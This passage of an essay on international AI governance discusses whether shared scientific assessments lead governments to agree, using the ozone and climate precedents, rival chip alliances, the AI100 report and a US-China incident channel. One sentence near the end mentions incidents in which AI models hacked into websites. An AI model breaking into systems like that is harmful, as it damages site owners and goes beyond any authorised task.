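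Very few countries could produce an equivalent for AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that countries' capacity to assess and manage AI's risks is still "deeply uneven". He added that the risks come from the most advanced models and also arise wherever people deploy AI without understanding local conditions. A foreign assessment is especially likely to miss the second kind of risk.

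Separate national reports also let each government quote the estimate it likes best, as governments could with ozone loss before the joint assessment of 1985. Gill wants international cooperation to make national approaches more compatible "without imposing a single model". National teams would need common definitions and tests for that, and an international assessment is still the obvious place to write them.

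### When governments disagree about interests

All these designs assume that governments would cooperate better if they agreed on the evidence. A sceptic could reply that governments understand the evidence well enough but want different things.

Recent events support the sceptic. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group with 26 signatories that aims to secure supplies for AI and reduce dependence on China. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, reports that China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 and that it soon had 37 members, mostly from the Global South. No discovery about what AI can do would settle which group should control the chips and minerals. The division is incomplete, since Kazakhstan belongs to both groups and Singapore, a Pax Silica partner, still cooperates with China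 on AI.

Poorer and richer countries also differ over which dangers matter. Goldberg writes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that governments may agree that AI poses risks but disagree sharply about what those risks are.

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a scientific study run by Stanford University, publishes a report every five years. In the report of 10 November 2026, a panel led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford reached a similar verdict. One of the report's 12 main conclusions, as listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), is that AI governance is "fragmented and increasingly framed in terms of national security". The panel found little agreement among states on the direction of governance.

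Press accounts differ on how harshly the report judges international talks. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing Japan's Yomiuri, the panel found that the talks since Bletchley had brought no progress and that the resulting declarations had no legal force. The panel also thought rules would require cooperation between the United States and China, which both treat AI as a race they must win. *L'intelligenza artificiale corre più veloce dei governi*, on the Italian blog of Beppe Grillo, reports limited progress towards legally binding commitments. The milder version is easier to defend, because the United States and China had agreed in September on a channel for reporting AI incidents, although this is far from a common rule.

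Governments had a shared assessment for much of this period, beginning with the interim report of May 2024, and it did not bring them to agreement. That is a short time, but the older cases also give reason to doubt that a shared assessment leads to agreement. The Montreal Protocol came two years after the joint ozone assessment, while the Paris Agreement came 25 years after the climate panel's first report. The difference reflects commercial interests rather than better science. The largest maker of CFCs expected to sell substitutes, while oil producers had no such prospect.

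Pouget and colleagues would accept much of this, since they call shared scientific understanding a "necessary precondition" for past progress, not a guarantee of cooperation. Even "necessary" seems too strong for a first step, because the United States and China agreed on their incident channel while the US government was keeping its distance from both AI assessments.

The channel is also the best reply to the sceptic, because it shows what happens when rivals find a common interest. Delo points out that neither government's leading companies give it the information the channel would need. No American federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills to require this have stalled in Congress. The two governments want to warn each other, but they may not know when there is something to warn about. A shared assessment could help with this gap in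 the evidence as well as with definitions.

Interests can also change. Gill told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026, up from about 50 the year before. He connected the concern to incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites. An assessment can help officials decide whether such an incident was isolated or part of a pattern.

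Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may be politically possible only after a crisis. If so, governments will have no time to commission a review then, and will have to negotiate with whatever definitions, tests and measurements they already share.
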